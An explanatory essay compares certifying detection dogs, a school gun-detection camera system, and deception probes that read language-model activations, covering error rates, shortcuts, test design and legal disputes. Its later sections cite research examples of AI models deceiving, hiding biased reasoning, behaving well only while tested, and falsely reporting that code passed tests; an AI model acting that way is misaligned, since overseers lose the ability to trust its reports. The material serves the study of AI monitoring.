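# Certifying Opaque Detectors and the People Who Read Their Alerts

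## Opaque detectors, their alerts and the people who read them

A detector is a trained animal or model that signals when its input resembles what it learned to find. The thing its users want to find is the target, and the signal is the alert, such as a dog sitting down or a score passing a threshold. Unlike a metal detector, which follows a rule that an engineer wrote, these detectors learn from examples. A trainer rewards a dog for sitting beside explosives but not for sitting elsewhere. Engineers give labeled pictures to a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm changes the numbers until the outputs match the labels. Such detectors are called opaque because neither the trainer nor the engineers have a description of what the detector responds to, even though the engineers have all of the network's numbers.

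An alert has no effect until someone, called the interpreter, reads it and judges the target present, absent or undetermined. A dog's interpreter is its handler. The detector and interpreter form a team, and police forces have long tested dog teams formally and relied on the certificates of those that passed. Neural networks now do similar work on school cameras and, experimentally, inside other AI systems. Like police forces with dogs, the people who rely on these networks must decide how far to trust a detector whose inner workings nobody can read.

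### Three kinds of detector

Detection dogs search for explosives, drugs, human remains, bed bugs and other things, mostly by smell. *Canine Olfaction* (Kokocińska-Kusiak, Woszczyło and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 12–13% of each breath goes straight to the olfactory region of the nose, where odor molecules collect. Each receptor cell there carries only one type of receptor, and dogs seem to identify an odor by the combination of receptors the odor sets off, so they can recognize more odors than they have receptor types. This anatomy doesn't show what a particular dog has learned to alert to. Its handler can find that out only by watching what the dog does.

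Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells an image classifier that examines footage from a school's existing cameras for visible guns. Such software labels each object in a frame (as a dog, a person or a possible gun, for example) and sends frames with possible guns to human reviewers, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026).

A deception probe is a detector that engineers attach to another AI system. While a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, produces an answer, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations. The probe is a small classifier that takes those activations as its input. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

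score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

An alert is a score above some threshold. Researchers choose the weights by fitting them to answers already labeled honest or deceptive. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) did this with models that argued for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on small models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and more than 90% on the reasoning versions of such models. The researchers also looked for other directions in the activations that carried the same information, by removing each one they found and searching again. They counted 20 in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A person can therefore read every weight in a linear probe and still not know what it is detecting.

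### From target to action in a dog search

Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested 56 working dog teams at three sites in the United States. For one of the room searches, they hid 115 grams of an explosive at least half an hour beforehand so that its odor could spread. The room also contained an empty container as a blank, and crayons, steak seasoning and shampoo as distractors, which are non-targets that might draw a false alert. The handler had three minutes to search and did not know how many targets there were or where they were.

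The explosive is the target. Its vapor reaches the dog's nose, and something in that vapor is the cue, the feature of the input that the detector responds to. The alert is the dog's trained response, such as sitting. The handler notices the alert and makes the call by saying aloud that the dog has alerted and where. In the trial, an evaluator told the handler whether the call was right. In a railway station nobody can do that, and the action follows directly from the call. Officers clear the building or let people back in.

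The dogs in these trials gave their most frequent false alerts to marker pens and anti-static bags. Trainers commonly label their containers with such pens and store explosives in such bags, so some dogs may have learned an odor that accompanies explosives in training but has nothing to do with bombs. A cue that accompanies the target in training or testing, but not reliably in use, is called a shortcut.

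As Karpinsky and colleagues point out, a dog search has more places for a mistake than most forensic work, because both the dog and the handler make judgments. The dog may miss an explosive or alert where there is none. Even when the dog is right, the handler may make a mistake, for example by missing a brief alert or by seeing it and explaining it away. An outsider who learns only that the team walked past a bomb cannot tell whether the dog or the handler failed, because only the handler's call is reported.

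### From target to action on a school camera

On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating Doritos outside the school after football practice when Omnilert's software mistakenly detected a gun. Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with some item extending slightly beyond his fingers, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Omnilert's spokesperson put more emphasis on the bag, telling The Banner that its coloring and the lighting had contributed, along with the way Allen held it. The students who were there have since sued. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that, according to their complaint, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%.

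Omnilert's monitoring staff then looked at the image, judged that it showed a gun and forwarded it. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) begins with that alert, at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed the alert and canceled it. But the principal had also received the alert, on a phone, and had enlarged the picture to study it. The inspector general found that zooming in could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him.

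The detector gave a false alert, and the vendor's reviewer misread it. A second group of reviewers read it correctly within two minutes, but the harm still happened because the response was based on the alert rather than on their reading. Fifteen people had received the notification, and the school system's position was that principals get these messages only for awareness. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends its alerts only to the security team.

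The opposite error, a missed gun, occurred in Nashville in January 2025, when a student at Antioch High School shot and killed a classmate while Omnilert's system was running. The company told Undark that the shooter had not brandished the weapon within view of any camera with gun detection switched on. If so, no visible sign of the gun reached the network, and testing the software on pictures of guns would not have revealed the fault, which lay in where the cameras pointed and which of them ran the software. In a lawsuit filed in May 2026, an injured student alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose such limits. Matthews notes that no court has established the allegations.

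### Counting hits, misses and false alerts

Suppose a team carries out 100 searches, and the people who set them up have put a target in 20.

| | Target present | No target | All searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team calls "present" | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Team calls "absent" | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of targets that the team calls, here 18 of 20 (90%). The false-alert rate is the share of target-free searches that it wrongly calls, here 8 of 80 (10%). The predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct, here 18 of 26 (69%). A commander deciding whether to deploy the team will look at the detection rate. The predictive value is more useful to someone whose suitcase the dog has just alerted to. Almost a third of the positive calls here are wrong, and that share would be larger if fewer of the searches contained targets.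 Plain accuracy, 90 correct calls in 100, is a poor summary, because a dog that never alerted would be correct in 80.

The false-alert rate also depends on the denominator, so anyone comparing two published rates has to check it first. Karpinsky and colleagues divide false alerts by the number of blanks and distractors, and a single room can hold several. If each of the 80 target-free searches above contained four distractors, the same 8 false alerts would be 8 in 320, or 2.5%.

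All three measures need a reference standard, which is an independent way of knowing whether the target was really there. In a test, the person who hid the explosive knows. Field records rarely include this information, as the Baltimore County figures show. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to police. Of every 1,000 flagged objects, roughly 40 reached the school system and fewer than one led to a police call. In their lawsuit, the students claim on this basis that more than 99% of alerts were false. Matthews fairly objects that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so an alert that didn't require police wasn't always a mistake. A worse gap is that nobody knows how many guns passed the cameras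 without an alert, so the left-hand column of the table can't be completed and the detection rate can't be calculated.

### What a certificate is and who issues one

A certificate is a statement by a named body that a detector or a team passed a stated test on a stated date. Several bodies certify American explosives dogs, including the North American Police Working Dog Association and the National Police Canine Association, and their tests differ. In December 2022 a committee of forensic specialists published a common standard, ANSI/ASB Standard 092, which requires a correct-alert rate of 90% and a false-alert rate below 10%. The imaginary team in the table would narrowly fail this standard if the examiner counted searches, but would pass easily if the examiner counted distractors.

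Official marks on AI detectors are newer and work differently. ZeroEyes (2026), a competitor of Omnilert, advertises that its gun detector holds a full designation under the SAFETY Act, a US law that limits the liability of companies selling anti-terrorism technology. The designation covers the product, but not a principal who acts on its alerts. For deception probes, the nearest equivalent is the accuracy figure in a research paper, from a test that the probe's makers designed.

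Anyone who plans to rely on a certificate therefore needs to know whether the detector responds to the target or to a shortcut that was also present in the test. They also need to know how well the whole team performs, including the interpreter, and how long the result holds as dogs age, handlers leave and vendors update their software. Finally, they need to know what a pass proves about a particular alert in a place where nobody ran the test.

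### How dogs and networks differ

A network is a file that its owner can copy. If the settings stay fixed, the owner can run the same picture through it repeatedly and get the same score. The owner can also change one thing and leave the rest alone. Someone with access to the software could probably settle whether Allen's hand or his bag set off the Kenwood alert by removing the bag from the image, keeping the hand, and checking whether the score drops. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) recommends a similar test for language models, in which researchers place the model in closely related scenarios and measure how its behavior changes.

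No one can run a dog twice on the same input, because by the second pass it has already been in the room and may be tired. Karpinsky and colleagues cite an experiment in which the accuracy of dogs on a treadmill fell from about 87% to below 45% on weak odors. Heat and some medicines also lower performance. Kokocińska-Kusiak and colleagues list an antibiotic, metronidazole, that made working dogs worse at detecting explosives. But unlike a fault in one dog, a fault in a network is present in every copy, and Baltimore County used one product to monitor more than 7,000 cameras.

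Engineers can also record every activation in a network while it runs, which nobody can do with a dog at work. The dozens of directions in the deception study suggest that this access helps less than it might seem to, but it allows experiments that can't be done with dogs.

A handler who expects a find at the third locker may slow down there, and the dog, which watches its handler, may respond to that, much as the horse Clever Hans took his answers from the people questioning him. An image classifier receives only pixels and has no access to the reviewer's expectations. The detector can still influence the people who interpret its alerts, since Omnilert's reviewers and clients may receive an enlarged picture with the suspected weapon highlighted. The company's spokesperson told The Banner that the Kenwood image still looked like a gun to most people, even to those who knew it wasn't one.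 Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. Both could examine the image, but a dog handler can't smell what the dog smelled and has to judge the alert from the dog's behavior and the surroundings.

Labeling test examples is harder for the deception probe than for the other two detectors. An examiner can open the suitcase or search the student. Smith and colleagues are concerned with deception as an attempt to produce a false belief in somebody for a purpose, so labeling an example means making a claim about what the model believes and wants. They argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can label with confidence. Unlike a block of explosive, a model might also realize it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

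## Stating what the detector is meant to detect

An examiner can't score an alert as right or wrong until someone has written down what the detector is meant to detect. A usable specification has four entries: the target, the cue that should reveal it, the cases that must not count, and the reference standard. For a gun detector on a school camera, the target might be a real firearm in someone's hand, and the cue might be its outline in the picture. Phones, toy guns and bags of chips must not count. The reference standard would be a search by a police officer.

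Writing the entries side by side can show that no detector could meet the specification. Some toy guns have the same outline as real ones, so a network that relies on outline can't report the real guns without also reporting those toys. The school then has to change the target to "an object that looks like a gun" and leave the people who read the alerts to tell real guns from toys.

### What a dog smells when it finds cocaine

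A substance has to reach the air before a dog can smell it, and many drugs and explosives barely evaporate. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020) gives the vapor pressure of cocaine, a measure of how readily it turns to vapor, as 3 × 10⁻⁷ torr at 20°C. As cocaine breaks down, it produces methyl benzoate, a smaller molecule whose vapor pressure is 10,000 times higher, at 3 × 10⁻³ torr. A dog trained on cocaine detects the methyl benzoate. Chemists could not have predicted this by looking for the most abundant vapor, because other compounds are more abundant than methyl benzoate in the air above a cocaine sample.

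A dog's detection threshold for cocaine is really a threshold for methyl benzoate. Street cocaine gives off much more of it than pharmaceutical-grade cocaine, so a dog that passes a test on the street drug might miss the purer one. The dog also cannot tell whether the methyl benzoate it smells came from cocaine.

Dogs can similarly detect several explosives by the odor of other compounds. HMTD hardly evaporates, but it degrades under ordinary conditions into compounds that dogs can smell. The amount of ammonia affects whether dogs find ammonium nitrate. Aluminum powder, an ingredient of some homemade explosives, gets its odor from the breakdown of its stearic acid coating. To people it smells rather like crayons. The evaluators in the field trial of 56 dog teams used crayons as a distractor, and if the resemblance holds for dogs too, a dog trained on this powder would have had some reason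 to alert to them.

The target can also be present without its cue. Lazarowski and colleagues describe measurements of aluminum powder that gave off plenty of odor on a cool morning but very little on a warm afternoon, because the sun's heat drove the odor off faster than the coating could produce it. Adding more of a substance doesn't necessarily produce much more vapor, since vapor leaves only from the surface. In one experiment, 10 milligrams of the explosive TATP in a vial produced 80 nanograms of vapor per liter of air. 200 milligrams, which covered the bottom of the vial, produced 160. Increasing the amount to 1,000 milligrams only made the layer deeper, and the vapor rose to just 190 nanograms per liter. A target entry that gives a weight but not the container or the exposed surface leaves the difficulty of the search largely unspecified.

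The cue entry is a prediction, and training can make it wrong. When trainers stored several explosives together, the more volatile ones probably contaminated the rest, and the dogs learned to find only the explosives with the highest vapor pressures. In a preliminary study, dogs trained on small amounts of an explosive were detecting plasticizer from the pipettes used to prepare the samples. The cases that must not count should therefore include clean examples of everything that accompanies the target in training, such as gloves, packaging and containers.

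### Odor that the target left behind

Suppose a dealer keeps cocaine in a drawer for a week and takes it away on Monday. On Tuesday a dog alerts by sitting down in front of the drawer. The same alert is correct if the target is the odor of cocaine and false if the target is cocaine itself.

How long such residual odor lasts depends on the substance, the surface and the weather. Lazarowski and colleagues cite studies in which dogs detected traces of narcotics or essential oils 2 to 48 hours after someone removed the source. Dogs have found traces of human remains in soil 667 days after removal. That alert would be useful to detectives looking for the place where a killer first buried a body, but an officer deciding whether to search a car wants to know what is in it now.

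The choice can decide whether a team passes its test. The imaginary team described earlier made 8 false calls in 80 target-free searches, just missing the American standard, which requires a false-alert rate below 10%. Suppose one of those calls came at a locker where an examiner had hidden a target the day before. If residual odor counts as a target, that call becomes a correct detection. The false-alert rate is then 7 in 79 (8.9%), the detection rate is 19 in 21 (90.5%), and the team passes.

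A handler can also use residual odor as an excuse for any alert that turns up nothing. Lazarowski and colleagues recommend keeping records of where targets have been, to help identify alerts that seemed false but were correct. The same records can rule out residual odor if they show that no target has ever been in the locker. Nobody has such records for a public street, so nobody can confirm or rule out the explanation there.

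### When the law changes the target

In 2019 Indiana legalized hemp, defining it as the parts of a cannabis plant that contain no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC. Cannabis above that limit is still illegal marijuana. Hemp and marijuana smell the same, so the smell that dogs trained on marijuana respond to can now come from a legal plant.

Two other entries changed with the target. Hemp is now among the cases that must not count, and the reference standard must include measuring THC, since identifying the plant is no longer enough. An Indiana appeals court has reversed a marijuana conviction because the prosecution didn't prove that the plant material exceeded the THC limit. Retesting a dog on its old training samples wouldn't reveal any of these changes, because the dog would presumably score as well as before.

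American courts disagree about how much such a dog's alert now counts as evidence. Police generally need probable cause to search a car, roughly a fair probability that they will find contraband. In Florida, Chief Judge Edwards (2025) ruled in *Stephon Ford v. State of Florida* that an alert can't supply probable cause on its own if the dog cannot distinguish illegal cannabis from hemp or medical marijuana. Ford's conviction still stood because the trial judge had followed the precedent of the time (Saunders, 2025). Another judge in the case, Jordan Pratt, pointed out in a passage quoted by Ganjapreneur, a cannabis trade publication, that some dogs' alerts can still be enough. Trainers can teach a dog to ignore cannabis or to signal it differently from other drugs, so that its alert to those drugs indicates contraband.

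In February 2026, an Indiana court upheld a search involving a drug dog named Rasse. He was certified to detect marijuana, methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin, and his alert didn't show which of them he had smelled. Judge Weissmann (2026), in *Adkins, Jr. v. State*, reasoned that hemp was one lawful explanation against several unlawful ones, so it weakened the alert without making it worthless. However, the number of explanations is a poor guide to their likelihood, because four rare ones can be less likely together than one common one. In a town where many drivers carry hemp and few carry heroin, most alerts could have a lawful cause. Weissmann's decision has firmer support in what the officer already knew. The driver had outstanding felony warrants, and the officer had seen his car at a known drug house earlier that day.

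Tennessee's highest court likewise treats an alert as one part of the total circumstances, according to the Tennessee State Courts' *Tennessee Supreme Court Clarifies Probable Cause for Search*. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the alert more weight in December 2025. The State Bar of Michigan's summary of *United States v. Saine* (2026) explains that the court held an alert presumptively sufficient for probable cause, relying on the U.S. Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Florida v. Harris*. The defendant's *Saine Petition* (2026) asks the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether that can be right when the alert may signal legal hemp.

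Presiding Judge McMullen of the Tennessee Court of Criminal Appeals, concurring in *State of Tennessee v. Ariana Elizabeth Major*, thinks these cases have missed the main issue. Courts have not treated a dog's sniff as a search, on the theory that it discloses only contraband. If the sniff also discloses a legal plant, police may need probable cause before they use the dog at all. McMullen notes that other states have disagreed on this. Colorado's Supreme Court decided in 2019, after the state had legalized marijuana possession, that the sniff is a search. Wyoming's decided in 2023 that legalizing hemp had not made it one.

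### Labeling deception in a language model

The first problem with deception detectors is the reference standard. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined the test sets researchers use for them and found three reasons to distrust the labels.

Some behavior that misleads people may just be a reflex. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The second explanation becomes more likely if the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly skeptical. In their AI example, a model summarizes loan applications for another copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities but penalized any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe applicants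 of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons or just picked up a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries alone aren't enough to tell which.

Role-play causes a different difficulty. Researchers often get a model to deceive by giving it a part in a story. In one example from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice. The answer is dishonest by MASK's rules because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But a novelist who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader, and Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini wasn't either. When they asked several models whether such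 prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones judged most of them unconvincing. The researchers concede that asking may have made the artificiality more noticeable.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. This can mislead examiners, who often find out what a model believes in one conversation and then label a contradictory answer in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and it then identified itself as Qwen. A message telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the MASK characters, but usually did not make it stop identifying as Qwen. The same message did work when the original instruction was to *pretend* to be Qwen. The researchers conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed the model's belief about its own identity, in which case its answer was false but not a lie.

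These problems are worse for models than for animals. An observer who knows what an animal wants can infer from its actions what it believes. A hungry dog that walks past a cupboard probably doesn't believe there is food in it. Nobody is as sure what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. In an ordinary conversation its only actions are its statements, so an examiner who catches it in a contradiction has no independent evidence of which statement it believes.

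### Five ways around the labels

Smith and colleagues considered five ways of avoiding these problems. One is to look for statements the model believes are false, whatever its purpose in making them. Researchers can produce such statements more easily than strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues argue that a detector for them would also catch strategic deception. That claim is too strong, since a model can mislead with a true statement that leaves something out. Such statements also aren't much easier to label than strategic deception, because an examiner still has to separate known falsehoods from honest mistakes, decide whether lines spoken in a story count, and check that the prompt hasn't changed the model's beliefs.

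Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is generally clear. But an examiner who relies on this text will label deception as honest whenever the model did not write down its intent. A detector that responds only to written talk of deceiving would then look as good as one that detects deception itself. Smith and colleagues consider this way of labelling sound for the models of late 2025, but expect it to become less reliable if later models write their reasoning in code or do more of it without writing anything.

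Engineers can also try to give a model a known belief, for example by training it on invented documents that present a false claim as true. If the belief took hold and the model then denied the claim, the examiner would know it was lying. But checking that the belief took hold means investigating the model's beliefs in the same way as before. Other researchers have found that the training sometimes fails, especially if the claim is implausible. The check is even harder if the engineers have also trained the model not to confess. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect more than the model's statements. For instance, a model that has learned to believe its user is a woman may treat the user differently even if it never reveals the belief.

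Researchers could instead study models as they carry out tasks. A model that edits files and runs programs may do something that contradicts its own report, which is better evidence than two conflicting statements. But real settings allow more explanations for what the model did, including a reflex learned in training. Smith and colleagues also think it quite possible that current models do not deceive strategically in such settings.

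The remaining option is to train a detector on simple deception and hope it works on strategic deception too. It might, since similar hopes have been fulfilled elsewhere in machine learning. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could show it had worked. A developer would want evidence that it worked before doing anything as costly as pausing a deployment because of an alert.

Even with better labels, the cue entry would remain uncertain. A probe can succeed only if some pattern in the model's activations recurs whenever the model deceives. Smith and colleagues give the analogy of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside and opens an attack by another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks even if no part of the program represents the concept, because each attack may emerge separately from the search through possible moves. If deception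 arises in a similar way, the pattern a probe uses to detect some deceptions may be absent from others.

### Error rates without a reference standard

A detector's measured error rate depends on the labels used to score it, though it may still be possible to certify that rate without a trusted reference standard. In one MASK transcript, a model working for a church with a rodent problem admits that the staff know about the rodents, then invents reassuring details about where they are. MASK's rules count the answer as honest because the model told the truth about the one fact that the benchmark checks. Smith and colleagues used a second language model to judge whole transcripts, and it classed this one as deceptive. An alert on the transcript would therefore be a false positive under MASK's label but correct under the second model's.

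But an imperfect reference standard can still give a range for the detection rate. Suppose a test contains 100 transcripts labeled deceptive, the detector alerts on 90, and examiners can show that at least 80 of the labels are right. The detection rate could be as low as 70 in 80, or 87.5%, if the 10 missed transcripts are all genuine deceptions, and as high as 100% if they are all mislabeled. If examiners can show only that at least 20 of the labels are right, the range is 50% to 100%. If 10 or fewer might be right, the detector could have missed every genuine case, and the test provides no information about its detection rate. Smith and colleagues give good reasons to think that tests of strategic deception may be in this position, and nobody can certify a detection rate for that target until someone produces examples that examiners can trust.

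It is easier to put an upper bound on false alerts. If a detector alerts on 20 of 10,000 ordinary conversations, it has raised at most 20 false alerts, no matter how many of those conversations contain what it is meant to detect. This bound is useful to whoever reviews the alerts, but the detection rate is still unknown.

Smith and colleagues propose a way to show that a detector helps without labeling individual statements. In a game that rewards skillful lying, two equally capable players should each win half the time. If one of them receives the detector's output and then wins more often, the detector is providing useful information. It might still be using a shortcut, though. In the game Werewolf, players secretly assigned the role of werewolf have the most reason to lie, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the role instead of the lies. Testing it on several related games would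 help to expose this. The test would measure only the gain in win rate, and nobody could work out from that how often the detector misses a lie.

An examiner can also certify a narrower behavior. Suppose a programming model reports that its code passed every test, while the log shows that two tests failed. The log serves as a reference standard, so nobody has to know what the model believed or wanted. Smith and colleagues agree that behavior researchers can specify in this way is a useful target and harder to fake, but they accept that it is a different target. A detector of false test reports will catch careless mistakes as well as lies, so its certificate should say "false test reports," not "deception." Similarly, a certificate for a dog like Rasse would be accurate if it described the odor of cannabis and made no claim about marijuana.

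The table below compares a specification for a dog that searches luggage for cocaine with one for a probe that looks for strategic deception. The dog's users want to find the drug itself, so residual odor doesn't count.

| Entry | Dog | Can the examiner fill it in? | Deception probe | Can the examiner fill it in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Street cocaine in a closed bag, with a stated weight and wrapping | Yes | An attempt by the model to cause a false belief in order to achieve something | In words, but without agreed examples |
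| Cue | Methyl benzoate vapor | Yes, as a prediction to test | A pattern of activations that recurs whenever the model deceives | No, since there may be no such pattern |
| Must not count | Clean packaging and gloves; bags that held cocaine earlier | Yes | Honest mistakes, reflexes, role-play and sincere statements of a changed belief | By name, but examiners can't reliably sort transcripts into these groups |
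| Reference standard | A laboratory analysis of the sample and a record of where the examiner has put it, now and in the past | Yes | An independent way of knowing what the model believed and intended | No |

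## Building the test and choosing how many trials

A test built from a complete specification should contain items that would catch a detector relying on the wrong cue, and enough of them that a pass is unlikely to be luck. Certification tests for dogs usually include many of the right items but far too few trials.

### What each item rules out

If an examiner hides explosives in ten cans and the dog sits at all ten, it may have smelled the explosives, or it may sit at every can. The examiner can tell which by including empty cans, called blanks. But a dog that ignores empty cans may still be detecting the packaging rather than the explosives, so Lazarowski and colleagues recommend matched blanks, which contain clean packaging and gloves. For dogs that detect a disease, the matched blanks are samples from patients of the same age and sex who don't have that disease, including some who have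 a different disease of the same organ.

Some searches should contain no target. If a wheel of six cans always holds one target, a dog that has passed five empty cans can alert at the sixth without smelling anything. Dogs tend to give false alerts at the last position. Blank searches make that strategy fail, and they stop the handler from inferring that the dog must have missed something whenever it doesn't alert.

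Distractors expose subtler mistakes. Moser, Bizo and Brown (2019), in *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs*, point out that snapdragon flowers give off methyl benzoate, the compound that dogs smell when they find cocaine. A dog that alerts to snapdragons has correctly detected the compound, but no cocaine is there. Lazarowski and colleagues want distractors to smell about as strong as the target, since a dog could otherwise pick out the target by strength alone. They also want some distractors to be new to the dog. Dogs are attracted to new things, so one that alerts to an unfamiliar sample of explosive among familiar household items may only be reacting to its novelty.

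An examiner who hides a target also leaves a trail by walking to the hiding place and touching things there, and a dog can follow it unless the examiner has touched other objects in the room as well. Hall and Wynne (2018), in *Odor mixture training enhances dogs' olfactory detection of Home-Made Explosive precursors*, used a stricter check. Their dogs put their noses into a port, and a machine released odors through valves. After each round of testing, the researchers removed all the odors and ran the machine as before, still treating one channel as the target. A dog that could still tell "target" from "non-target" would have been responding to something other than odor, such as the click of a valve.

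A row of cans can test whether a dog recognizes an odor, but not whether the team can find a bomb in a parking garage. There the odor seeps out of a closed trunk and drifts, and the handler has to bring the dog close enough to smell it. Realistic concealment tests those skills but makes the results harder to interpret, because a dog that misses the target or doesn't respond to a distractor may never have come close enough to smell it. Lazarowski and colleagues describe one solution, in which researchers chose points in the search area, kept them secret from the handlers and recorded whether each dog checked them.

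### Examples the detector has not met before

A detector can also pass by memorizing its training examples. In one study, dogs learned to pick out urine samples from patients with prostate cancer, but they did worse on samples from new patients. Lazarowski and colleagues take this to mean that the dogs had memorized the individual samples instead of learning the smell of the disease.

Something similar happens with explosives. Potassium chlorate is an oxidizer that bomb makers mix with fuel. Lazarowski and Dorman trained Labrador retrievers on the pure chemical, then tested them on four mixtures containing it. They found that 87% of the dogs missed at least one mixture. Moser and colleagues, apparently describing the same experiment, report that only six of 16 dogs reached 75% correct on the mixtures. The two figures are compatible, because a dog that finds three of the four mixtures has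 missed one but still reaches 75%. By either count, a test on pure potassium chlorate would have been a badly misleading guide to how these dogs would do against a real bomb.

The results for ammonium nitrate were less dramatic. Moser and colleagues cite an experiment with 15 dogs trained only on the pure chemical. The dogs were correct on 67% of trials with fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate, 73% with ammonium nitrate in soil, and 69% with ammonium nitrate and flaked aluminum.

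Varied training may help dogs recognize new examples of a target odor. Hall and Wynne trained four dogs in two ways, using ammonium nitrate for one and hydrogen peroxide for the other. After training on the pure oxidizer, the dogs detected it much less often in mixtures, but after training on mixtures that changed from trial to trial, they detected it just as well among ingredients they had never smelled. However, Dorman, Foster and Lazarowski (2021), in *Training with Multiple Structurally Related Odorants Fails to Improve Generalization*, found that training on several related chemicals did not help dogs recognize new variants of ammonium nitrate. Because the evidence is mixed, an examiner can't infer from a varied training record that a dog will recognize new examples, and has to include some in the test.

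### Standard 092 for explosives dogs

The common American standard for explosives dogs is ANSI/ASB Standard 092, *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021), from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' Standards Board. It requires an ordinary explosives team to search bags, rooms and vehicles, and to complete at least one other exercise, such as searching an open area or an aircraft, or taking an odor recognition test.

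| Search | Minimum size | Targets | Limit on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags or parcels | 10 items | At least 2, and at most 1 for every 5 items | 2 minutes per 10 items |
| Rooms | 3 rooms, at least one of them blank | At most 1 per room | 1.5 minutes per 100 square feet |
| Vehicles | 10 vehicles | At most 1 for every 5 vehicles | 2 minutes per vehicle |
| Open area | 22,500 square feet | At most 1 | 1 minute per 1,000 square feet |
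| Odor recognition | 18 containers | At least 6 | 2 visits to each container |

The test must include six kinds of explosive: TNT, ammonium nitrate, black powder, double-base smokeless powder, PETN and RDX. The examiner normally uses at least a quarter of a pound (0.11 kg) and hides it at least 30 minutes before the search. Chlorate mixtures are optional, as are the peroxide explosives TATP and HMTD. A dog can therefore earn the certificate without being tested on the kind of mixture that most of Lazarowski and Dorman's retrievers failed to detect.

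The odor recognition test can take place under controlled conditions, with identical perforated containers at least three feet apart. At least six containers hold explosives, and at least six others hold different distractors, such as crayons, dog food or soap. The team has to find every explosive. The AAFS Standards Board notes that success on this test does not indicate proficiency in working environments, so it can't replace the realistic searches.

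In those searches the team must find at least 90% of the targets and keep its false-alert rate to 10% or less. The text allows exactly 10%, though people sometimes give the limit as "below 10%," so the imaginary team with 8 false calls in 80 target-free searches would pass. The standard refers to a companion document for the formula. Its predecessor, SWGDOG's *General Guidelines* (2006), written by a working group on detector dogs, divides the false alerts by the number of objects without a target, such as bags.

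A warehouse has no fixed number of objects, so SWGDOG instead allows at most one false alert per area. Taken literally, this rule would let a team pass after giving a false alert in every warehouse it searched, and each alert would mean an evacuation for the people who work there.

The standard is weaker on matched blanks. It requires a distractor in at least one bag, but that distractor can be food or a toy. A note suggests adding clean packaging and gloves, and the standard recommends using targets the team hasn't trained on, but neither is required.

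Other tests are looser. The Global Forensic and Justice Center's *Detection Dog Certification Guidelines*, from Florida International University, advise examiners to use distractors in training but not in the test. The team must be right on 9 of at least 10 "finds," which include blanks. With eight targets and two blanks, a team can alert on one of the blanks and still pass with a false-alert rate of 50%.

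None of these pass marks comes from research on how teams with different scores perform at work. The foreword to the AAFS Standards Board's draft *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Illicit Drugs* (2025) says that nobody has validated the standard's training programs, and that it compiles expert opinion to make practice more consistent. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't ensure that teams perform well.

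### Splitting the data for an AI detector

Engineers commonly divide their labeled examples in two, train a network on the larger part and test it on the rest. If they divide the examples at random, the network can pass the way the cancer dogs did. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, five from each of 200 patients, and sets aside a random 200 for the test. For any test scan, each of the patient's other four scans has about a 20% chance of also being in the test set, so the chance that all four are is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Nearly every test scan therefore comes from a patient with at least one scan in the training set, and the network may score well by recognizing patients. Engineers can prevent this by keeping all five of a patient's scans in the same part.

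The same precaution applies to any source that several examples share. Neighboring frames of a video are almost identical, so a gun detector's makers should split their data by video, and probably also by actor and prop gun. Researchers building a deception probe should split by scenario. If they turn one story about a dishonest stock trader into 50 prompts by changing the names, a probe that trains on 40 of them and passes a test on the other ten may have learned only the story. An operator who wants to detect several kinds of lie should also keep at least one kind out of training. The high accuracies that Boxo and colleagues reported were for models defending wrong answers to factual questions, so an operator can't use them to predict how well such a probe would catch a model that lies about having finished a task.

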